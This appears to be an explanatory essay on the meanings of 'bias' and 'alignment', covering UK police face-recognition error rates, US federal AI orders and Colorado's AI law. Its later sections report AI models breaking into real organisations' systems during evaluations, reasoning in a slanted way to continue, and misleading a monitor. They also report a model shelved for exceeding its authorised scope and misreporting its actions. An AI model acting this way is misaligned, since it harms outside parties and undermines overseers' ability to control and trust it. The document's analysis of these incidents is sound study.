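Every British police force can also search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Officers run about 25,000 face searches a month, using software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software on pictures of 401 of the 2022 volunteers and about 180,000 police photographs. The last four columns show how often a search for somebody who was not in the database returned at least one wrong person.

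| Match threshold | Right person found, if in the database | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the differences by race in false matches were statistically significant. At 0.85 the laboratory considered them too small to assess, which doesn't mean they had disappeared. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people, and this difference was also statistically significant.

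In its *Summary* (2025) of this test, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, wrote that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results. This was true but misleading. The ministry did not state which threshold the police used, but wrote that at that threshold the software found the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of 0.80 and below reach 99%. The police were therefore apparently using a threshold at which at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database would return the wrong person.

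The people at risk from these errors are those whose photographs are in the database, since one of them could become a suspect. The laboratory pointed out that the mix of people the police search for can affect those at risk more than the algorithm's bias does. Using a threshold of 0.70 and assuming that searches follow arrest numbers, it estimated that white men would make up 29% of the wrong people at the top of the results and Black women 9%. But white men account for 69% of those arrests and Black women for 1%, so Black women would still appear far more often than their share of searches.

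The police had tried a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces got the change reversed because it gave them fewer potential suspects. They had a reason to want a low threshold, since even a correct match may get a low score when the security video is blurred. But if the threshold is part of the system, so is the decision to lower it, and the police can't attribute the resulting errors to the algorithm alone.

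The APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee the police, complained of a "concerning in-built bias", which was a fair description at the setting in use. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the data protection regulator wrote of "historical bias" and was disappointed that nobody had told the regulator sooner. The phrase could confuse a machine learning researcher, because in the taxonomy by Hellström and colleagues, historical bias exists in the world before anyone collects data. The regulator seems to have meant that the algorithm had been biased for some time. The Morning Star, a left-wing newspaper, wrongly told readers that the database tool checks live footage of passers-by.

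### A replacement "without bias"

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found a range of thresholds, from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, at which the software made no errors of either kind. Outside that range, results differed between ethnic groups. At a threshold of 7727, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people, and these differences were statistically significant.

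Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) described this fairly, as settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". In a news report from that time, preserved in the AI Incident Database, the ministry said the algorithm had "no statistically significant" bias and did not mention settings. By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

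That last statement is false, although the new algorithm seems much better than the old one. The wide range of error-free thresholds is good evidence of this improvement, because it means that the scores for matching and non-matching faces were far apart. But only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. By the rule of 3, finding no false matches among 60 people is compatible with false matches for up to 5% of such people. Having about ten pictures of each volunteer helps less than it seems to, because software that mistakes a face for someone else's may do so repeatedly. In the 2023 test, both false alerts at a threshold of 0.62 came from the same person.

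The conditions were also easier than in police work. The volunteers' pictures were mostly clear, and the researchers took them all within a day or two. The national database is over 100 times the size of the one in the test, and by Mansfield's rule, false matches, while rare, increase roughly in proportion to database size. A false match rate of 1 in 2,000, which a test this small could miss, would become about 1 in 20 in the national database. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) reported using the 2022 data again to test another live system in March, so anything unusual about these 400 or so people could affect the results for four products.

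The Home Office's other reassurance was that trained officers check every match. In December 2025 it wrote that the police were confident these checks protected the public from the old algorithm's bias, and it asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors' findings from November. Some investigators "didn't know that [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", and in a few cases officers had relied on the results too heavily. The inspectors also found that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

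Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force stopped using its live cameras after a study found that Black people were "significantly more likely" to be identified. People can be identified more often without being misidentified more often, and the two call for different remedies.

British law already requires the police to look for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government promised new legislation and an independent oversight body, and said it wants independent testing of any such technology "against bias or discrimination of age, gender or race". If a product can pass by showing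 no statistically significant difference, its maker will benefit from a small test. Parliament could instead set the largest error rate it will accept for any group and require the tester to show that the true rate is lower. To show with 95% confidence that software falsely matches fewer than 1 in 1,000 Black women, a laboratory would need to test about 3,000 of them and find no false matches.

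## Bias and truth: federal orders on AI and Colorado's discrimination law

The Home Office called its new face recognition software "without bias", using "bias" to mean differences in error rates between groups of people. When US federal agencies buy chatbots, the Trump administration uses "unbiased" to mean that a model's answers are truthful and politically neutral. By that definition, a developer who adjusts a model to treat groups more equally may be adding bias. Colorado had passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination" that made companies responsible for watching for such inequalities between groups. By April 2026 the federal government was asking a judge to invalidate that law.

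### What "unbiased" means to a federal buyer

President Trump signed the first of two relevant orders, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas ..." (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

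This sense of bias differs from the statistician's. A model that faithfully copied a left-leaning collection of text would have no systematic error relative to its data, but few people would call it neutral. It is less clear whether the model would break the order, which bans built-in judgments only when they are intentional.

The order's most persuasive example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures. Truth is a good standard for a picture of the Founding Fathers, because there is a historically correct answer about what they looked like. But if a user asks for a picture of "a nurse", a developer could match the share of men among today's nurses, show equal numbers of men and women, or leave whatever mix the training data produces, and none of the pictures would be false. The order's definition of DEI nevertheless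 includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", with no exception for requests like this one. LeCun's remedy for PULSE, training on equal numbers of faces from each category, might count as manipulation.

The same definition covers the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, so the two principles can conflict. Whether employers treat identical résumés differently depending on the applicant's name is a factual question, but a chatbot might have to mention a concept that the order classes as ideology to answer it truthfully.

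In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the principles. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes it more even-handed on paper. Agencies must ask every vendor for a usage policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, instructions for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Each agency can decide whether to ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests as well, and there is no passing score. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated this requirement when it reported that vendors would have to "measure and disclose political bias". The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

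The office's only example of a test uses "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". A tester might ask a model for one essay in favor of a higher minimum wage and another against it, then compare their length and quality. "Neutral" then means symmetrical, which fits Waters and Honenberger's definition of bias as a departure from a standard of symmetry. This works well when both sides have a reasonable case. But if one essay is supposed to argue that vaccines cause autism and the other that they don't, a model that argues both equally well has arguably failed at truth-seeking. So before measuring anything, the tester has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides, and people with different politics will disagree about that. A vendor that chooses its own prompt pairs therefore largely decides what counts as neutral, and Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors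 evaluate themselves.

### What Colorado prohibited

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which the use of AI results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" because of race, sex, age, disability, religion or another protected trait. Its rules on such discrimination applied to software that made, or was a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

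Developers of such software, and businesses that used it, had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A business generally had to assess each system at least once a year. A business that turned someone down had to give the main reasons and let the person correct wrong data and appeal. A company that met the act's requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. None of these duties included a target like the four-fifths rule.

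The two texts overlap less than the later dispute suggests. Trump's July order covers language models that federal agencies buy, whereas Colorado's rules on discrimination covered software that helped make certain decisions about people. Those rules did not apply to chatbots that only answered questions. The written exemption required a chatbot to have a usage policy banning "discriminatory or harmful" content, but the discrimination rules did not cover a chatbot without such a policy either, as long as nobody used it for one of the listed decisions.

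The order and the act could still conflict over the same product. Suppose a company sells a language model that ranks job applicants. The company finds that the model ranks older applicants too low, adjusts it, and keeps a record of the change. In Colorado, this record would have been evidence of reasonable care. If the company then offered the model to a federal agency, the agency could ask about any changes made to comply with rules "from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government", and the same record might count against the company.

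### The argument from truthful outputs

Trump's second order, published in December (Federal Register, 2025), concerned state laws on AI. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The order left out the word "unlawful", which comes just before this phrase in the statute.

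The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary to identify laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". It also gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws.

Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

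1. A model's prediction is true if it matches the data.
2. Changing the prediction to reduce a difference between groups makes it less true.
3. Colorado's act required companies to make such changes.
4. Therefore, Colorado's act required companies to produce falsehoods.

The problem with the first premise is that the data can mismeasure what matters. Suppose a company trains a program on supervisors' ratings, which run from 1 to 5, to predict who will be good at sales. The men and women on its staff sell equal amounts, but supervisors rate the women half a point lower. The program will then predict 4 for a man and 3.5 for a woman who would sell just as much. Both predictions match the ratings. Adding half a point to the woman's score would make it a worse prediction of her rating but a better guide to her sales. But the company needs the sales figures to know this. Without them, the half-point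 adjustment is a guess and might make the scores less accurate.

Good data can support more than one prediction about the same person. Imagine 1,000 loan applicants from the same neighborhood, 200 of whom would default. A program that uses only their neighborhood gives each of them a 20% risk. A second program also uses whether they have always paid the rent on time. Of the 500 applicants who have, 50 would default, so it gives each of them a 10% risk. Of the other 500, 150 would default, so it gives each of them a 30% risk. In both programs, the predicted risk matches the default rate among the applicants who receive it. An applicant with a good rent record therefore has a 20% risk according to one program and a 10% risk according to the other. Both figures are true because each describes how often people with certain recorded traits default, but somebody has to choose which traits to record.

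This example is also a problem for the second premise. If the lender accepts only risks below 15%, the first program turns down everyone in the neighborhood, including 800 people who would have repaid. The second accepts 500 people, of whom 450 would repay. If most residents of the neighborhood are Black and most of the lender's other applicants are white, switching to the second program would both reduce the racial gap and make the predictions more accurate. Raghavan and Kim similarly observe that developers can often find equally accurate models with very different gaps.

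The argument also treats decisions as if they were statements. A statement such as "This applicant has a 12% risk of default" can be misleading or badly supported, while a decision to approve the loan can be unwise or unjust but not false. Colorado's act concerned decisions, and a lender can change whom it approves without changing its predictions, for example by accepting risks of up to 12% instead of 10%. When the Supreme Court stopped Los Angeles from charging women more for their pensions, the city could still estimate that women live longer than men on average, but it had to stop using that difference to set individual women's payments.

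The act probably did not require companies to equalize results. Its definition covered only "unlawful" differences, so a company could presumably have used the defenses that discrimination law already allowed, such as showing that a practice was necessary to the business. That uncertainty may be why the federal order used the words "may even force".

The argument would be much stronger against a law about what chatbots tell people. Users understand a chatbot's answer to a question about crime rates as a statement, so a state that required a wrong answer would be requiring a falsehood, which Colorado's act did not do.

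### When an adjustment does cost accuracy

Supporters of the order can drop the general argument and still make a good point, because some adjustments do make predictions worse. Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,000 borrowers each. It knows from accurate records that 100 people in the first group and 200 in the second will default, but has no other information that helps predict who they are. If it gives everyone a 15% risk to make the groups equal, it overestimates defaults in the first group by 50 and underestimates them in the second by 50. If it also sets interest rates to cover expected losses, the first group pays for some of the second group's defaults.

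A legislature might decide that this is worth it, as it could with pensions. It should then say in the statute which decisions will use less accurate predictions, and how much less accurate they will be. Colorado's lawmakers didn't do this. The act required businesses to describe the steps they had taken against discrimination and any measures of performance they used, but not to report how much those steps had reduced accuracy. A cautious company might also have adjusted more than the law required, since it could not be sure which differences a court would find unlawful.

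If the lender sells its loans to an investor and describes 15% as its best estimate of each borrower's risk, it deceives the investor. It could avoid this by disclosing the adjustment. Trump's July order allows the same remedy for political judgments, because vendors can comply by publishing the model's instructions, specifications or test results. If a vendor can be "unbiased" after disclosing an ideological judgment, it is hard to see why a lender that discloses an adjustment for fairness would be deceiving anyone. A policy statement from the trade commission could not change this by itself, and courts would still have to decide whether a particular state law conflicted with the federal one.

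Chalmers's test, which bars the disputed words, shows how much of the conflict was about vocabulary. Both governments' aims can be described without "biased" or "discrimination". Federal officials want models whose developers don't secretly change the answers to suit a political view. Colorado wanted businesses to check whether their software put protected groups at an unlawful disadvantage. A lender could do both by making accurate predictions and having good reasons for its lending rules. The governments' real disagreement was over whether a business should have to justify a difference that nobody intended.

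### In court

That disagreement became explicit in the litigation. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Colorado's lawmakers could not agree on how to amend the act and only postponed it from February to June 30, 2026. On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, claiming that it compelled speech, regulated businesses outside the state, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

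JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported that xAI described developing a model as a form of expression. That description is in tension with the federal principles, because a developer who expresses something through a model has a viewpoint, while federal agencies are supposed to buy "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The First Amendment also protects much speech that is neither neutral nor true, so xAI could win on this ground without showing that its outputs are neutral or true.

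The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* noted that this was apparently the department's first attempt to overturn a state AI law since the December order. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported that the department complained of distorted outputs, but the department's constitutional claim was based on equal protection. It argued that the act violated this guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, which would push them to consider race and sex, and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

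The exemption covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Colorado could have replied that inviting more people to apply takes nothing from those who would have applied anyway. The department could have answered that an employer who used software to show a job advertisement only to women would be excluding men, and that the act would not have counted this as algorithmic discrimination. The federal objection to the exemption is stronger than the argument about truth, because the act did exempt unequal treatment for some purposes and not others.

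No court has decided the question. On the day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI not to enforce the act for now. Cole reported in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that the judge approved both the agreement and the intervention within hours.

### Colorado drops the term

On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which drops the phrase "algorithmic discrimination." It had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and lawmakers had been trying to revise the original since 2024. The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could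 delay it.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | "Algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI | "Automated decision-making technology" |
| Main duty | Reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| Meaning of discrimination | Defined in the act | Left to existing discrimination law |
| What an exempt chatbot's usage policy must ban | "Discriminatory or harmful" content | Use of its output in the decisions the act covers |

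The small change in the last row avoids a potentially endless argument about which content is harmful, because anyone can check whether a policy bans using a chatbot to choose tenants.

The new act also distinguishes facts from predictions. An applicant whose file shows the wrong salary can have it corrected, but a lender does not have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". This exemption is sensible if a risk score is not a report of fact. But an applicant who thinks a score is unfair can't get it changed by calling it inaccurate. The applicant has to ask for a human review instead, which the lender must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

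"Deceptive" has acquired two nearly opposite uses. Under Colorado's new act, a company that fails to tell people about its software commits a "deceptive trade practice". Under Trump's December order, the Federal Trade Commission was supposed to explain when a company would be deceiving people by altering a model's output to satisfy a state law.

Developers and businesses can still be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when their software discriminates, even though the phrase "algorithmic discrimination" was removed. Using a program is no excuse. Those laws, and how courts read them, will determine whether an unintended difference is unlawful. This was already true to some extent under the 2024 act, which covered only "unlawful" differences. The clearer losses are the duty to look for discrimination in advance and the yearly assessments, which might have revealed problems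 that a rejected applicant could never discover alone.

Opponents of the old phrase kept using it. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the December order, contrasts protections such as child safety and transparency with "Colorado-style ideological mandates". In July 2026, two months after Polis signed the replacement, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that still named the law against algorithmic discrimination.

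The arguments inside Colorado have become more practical. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on October 26 about proposed rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups asked him to reconsider the rules, arguing that they might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to prepare.

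## Alignment: doing what is asked and doing what is right

To align an AI model is to make its behavior match something, but people disagree about whether that is the wording of a request, the intention behind it, the developer's wishes, people's preferences or what is morally right. "Alignment" is also the name of a stage in building a chatbot and of a field of research. Unlike "bias", which had a statistical formula before machine learning borrowed the word, "alignment" had none, and its technical sense still varies with the speaker.

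### From King Midas to chatbot training

This worry predates the term "alignment." In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that before handing a task to a machine they can't effectively interfere with, people should check that they have given it the goal they actually want.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the problem of value alignment. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compared it to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. A machine that pursues a fixed goal may sacrifice anything its designers forgot to mention. Russell proposed machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from what people do. "Value" here means roughly what people prefer. This differs from both a moral principle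 and the meaning of "value" in reinforcement learning, which is expected reward.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a narrower definition in 2018, now known as intent alignment. An AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. If the AI buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges, Christiano would still call it aligned because it was trying to please the operator. His definition leaves out how competent the AI is and whether what the operator wants is good.

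In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI could be aligned with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behavior reveals, the preferences the person would have if better informed, the person's interests, and moral values. Following instructions literally gives people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to Midas. People can also intend or prefer things that hurt themselves or others. Gabriel favored aligning AI with moral values. Because people disagree about these, he thought developers should look for principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair.

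Chatbots then gave the word a more practical meaning. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could only continue a text. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a blog post by a researcher in AI safety, gives the example of a list that pairs "strawberry" and "orange" with their French names and ends with "apple". GPT-3 would add "pomme", but it did not reliably follow a plain request. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI changed this in 2022 by training such models on the judgments of about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own answers from best to worst. A second program, called a reward model, learned to give each answer a score r such that

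P(a rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. The researchers then trained the language model to write answers with high scores. Developers call this stage alignment, although the model learns to match a prediction of what raters like. The training therefore rewards a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one if raters prefer it.

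According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, before GPT-3 the word "alignment" was used mostly by people who worried that AI might destroy humanity. They used it for the technical problem of making an AI trustworthy enough to be left in charge, and sometimes for their whole community. After GPT-3, many other researchers used it to mean getting language models to do what we want. The blog post distinguishes this from getting them to *want* to do what we want, since a model can also fail to do what we want because it doesn't know how.

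### A swindler's assistant

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write letters persuading pensioners to pay in advance for roof repairs he never intends to make. The chatbot understands the plan and writes them well.

| What the model should match | Is it aligned? |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions | Yes |
| The user's intentions | Yes |
| The user's preferences | Yes |
| The user's interests | Perhaps not, if he is likely to go to prison |
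| The developer's intentions | No, if the developer forbids help with fraud |
| The raters' judgments | It depends on what the developer told the raters to reward |
| Moral values | No |

The answer about the raters raises a difficulty. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Contractors could have rated the same letters highly under one set of instructions and poorly under the other.

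An AI could also have excellent values and be useless to its owner. Baum imagines that philosophers discover the true moral theory and engineers build it into household robots. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back. The theory requires robots to help the neediest people first, so all the robots have left to build wells and weave mosquito nets. Even if everyone agreed about morality, someone would still have to decide how far a robot should put it ahead of its owner's instructions.

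### Anthropic's two verdicts

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that three of its models had entered real organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than "a model alignment failure". It says the models "did what their evaluation asked", though mostly under a false belief about where they were. Under Christiano's definition, the AI that bought apples can be defended in the same way.

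Anthropic soon changed its mind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published on August 31, blamed "two alignment issues" as well as poor operational security. On September 9 it published a full assessment, which added a fourth incident and called the models' actions misaligned. The assessment identified two faults, biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm).

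The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. To find out whether this explained its actions, the researchers restarted the run from several points and edited the evidence. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. When questioned about possible harm, the model admitted more if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answers.

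The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

Chalmers's test helps show what changed between July and September. With the word "alignment" removed, the July report claims that the models made an arguably reasonable mistake, and the September report claims that they read the evidence with a slant. Those claims conflict, and the new experiments support the September one. Anthropic conceded that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what the model had written.

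But the standard seems to have changed too. Anthropic already knew in July that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognizing a real system. Both reports say that the models pursued only the assigned task. The July report used this as evidence that alignment was not the main problem, while the September report treated it only as a reason to consider the misalignment less serious. In Gabriel's terms, the models followed their instructions, which didn't specify where they could look, but violated the intentions behind them, since nobody at Anthropic wanted them to enter a stranger's computer. The September standard is better, because an agent can pursue only its assigned goal and still violate the intention behind it, as whoever granted Midas's wish did.

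Intent alignment depends on what a system is trying to do, which is hard to establish. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A model's account of itself can also mislead the software that checks it. In one incident, an Anthropic monitoring program flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

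Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the program that ran the test was designed to provoke them. The models also correctly wrote each time that the situation was in some way fake.

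In a separate incident, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the incident can't be blamed on a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took "unsanctioned actions", meaning actions beyond the intended scope of the test, in nine of 43 runs. The word "unsanctioned" is useful here because it conveys that the model overstepped but implies nothing about the model's values.

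The September assessment also describes alignment as a kind of training. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, a gap within the usual variation. The company now thinks that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment that scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8, and the final Mythos 5 about 4.1. A model can therefore go through alignment training, do acceptably on alignment tests and still be misaligned.

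Most people learned about this from the news. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story, wrote of hacking and "unexpected behavior" and explained both faults without using the word "misaligned". General readers probably learned more from that than they would have from the technical term. The Register wrote that the fourth incident would be a crime "if perpetrated by a person", but Slashdot ran its report under the headline *Anthropic Reveals Fourth Likely Crime Committed By Its AI* (2026), which dropped the condition. Crimes of this sort usually require intent, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't agree on a closely related question. A week before the assessment, TechSpot's headline *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) made two claims. The first is a small admission, because no model is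 perfectly aligned. The second, that the models "went rogue", suggests that they had goals of their own, and Anthropic found no evidence of that.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On August 18, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused some work on its coming model, Astra. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, which it explained as "when AI goes against intended goals". But Altman seems to use "alignment" to mean a line of work, which can fall behind even if no particular model is misaligned. The Axios explanation also doesn't specify whose goals count. If the user's goals count, an assistant that helps a swindler as he intended is aligned.

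OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. The Lithuanian version of the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the smartest and best-aligned model in the world, while the Thai version calls it the smartest model and the one most in line with users' intentions. The Thai wording had to be specific, so a boast that might have been about good values became one about intent alignment. OpenAI was more guarded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document on the model's tests. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI expanded the discussion of the tests' limits, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

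In late September, The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests raised safety concerns. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. Citing OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

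Other headlines were vaguer or more dramatic. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) wrote that the model had missed the bar for safety, which could mean anything from rude answers to a danger to the public. Moon (2026) chose the more alarming of the two results for the headline *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. "Deceptive" fits a model that hides what it did better than one that leaves a step out of its summary, although both misinform the user.

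Both evaluations were about intent, since they checked whether the model kept to what someone had authorized and gave an accurate account afterwards. OpenAI would need other tests to catch a model that writes the swindler's letters, because it could pass both of these by writing only the letters he asked for and telling him so.

### Empty signifiers and "glosslighting"

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk et al., 2023) compares "alignment" to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a word that can unite people with different demands because it doesn't commit them to anything definite, such as "freedom" in a campaign slogan. Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to state which aspects of a model's behavior they mean, how they define those aspects, and who chose the definitions.

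In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) object instead that such words have several definite meanings, which different audiences pick up. They call ordinary ambiguity "innocent polysemy" and ambiguity that somebody gains from "strategic polysemy". Their main target is "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight", which means using a technically redefined word to call up its familiar meaning while keeping the technical definition to fall back on when challenged. On their account, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, while developers commit themselves only to narrow stand-ins, such as a reward model or a score on an ill-suited benchmark.

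This describes how "alignment" was used in 2026 better than calling the word empty does. Anthropic's two faults and OpenAI's two evaluations were specific, and readers were confused because they gave the word a different specific meaning.

LaCroix and colleagues want researchers and journalists to prefer literal descriptions, especially when they write for outsiders. They don't think scare quotes or footnotes are enough. They recall Drew McDermott, who complained in the 1970s that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested renaming such a part G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything. Chalmers's test works similarly.

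They also describe alignment literally, as how closely a model's outputs match "developer or user preferences". This is clearer than "aligned", but the "or" leaves open whose preferences count, which matters in the swindler's case because the developer and the user want opposite things. They add that one could speak more simply of a software bug or design defect, presumably in place of "misalignment". "Bug" would also mislead, because it suggests a faulty line of code that somebody can find and fix, whereas Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and couldn't identify a single cause.

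### What would count against the theory

LaCroix and colleagues think a misunderstanding that is foreseeable and that institutions reward is enough for glosslighting, even if nobody intends to deceive. This is reasonable as a claim about responsibility, since a company that knows its customers will misread a word shouldn't keep using it when a plainer one is available. The Thai launch page shows that a plainer word was available. But this definition also makes the theory harder to refute, because evidence about people's motives can't count against it.

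Researchers could test whether "aligned" reassures readers morally by showing people the sentence "This is the world's best-aligned model" and asking what it promises. If nearly everyone answered that the model follows users' intentions, companies could not use the word to reassure people morally. Nobody seems to have run quite this study, and LaCroix and colleagues rely mostly on examples and headlines. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, a post on a forum about AI risk, reports Twitter polls in which respondents split fairly evenly between taking the term to mean an AI with good goals and an AI that does what someone intends. That supports the charge of ambiguity, but people who answer polls about alignment are hardly typical newspaper readers.

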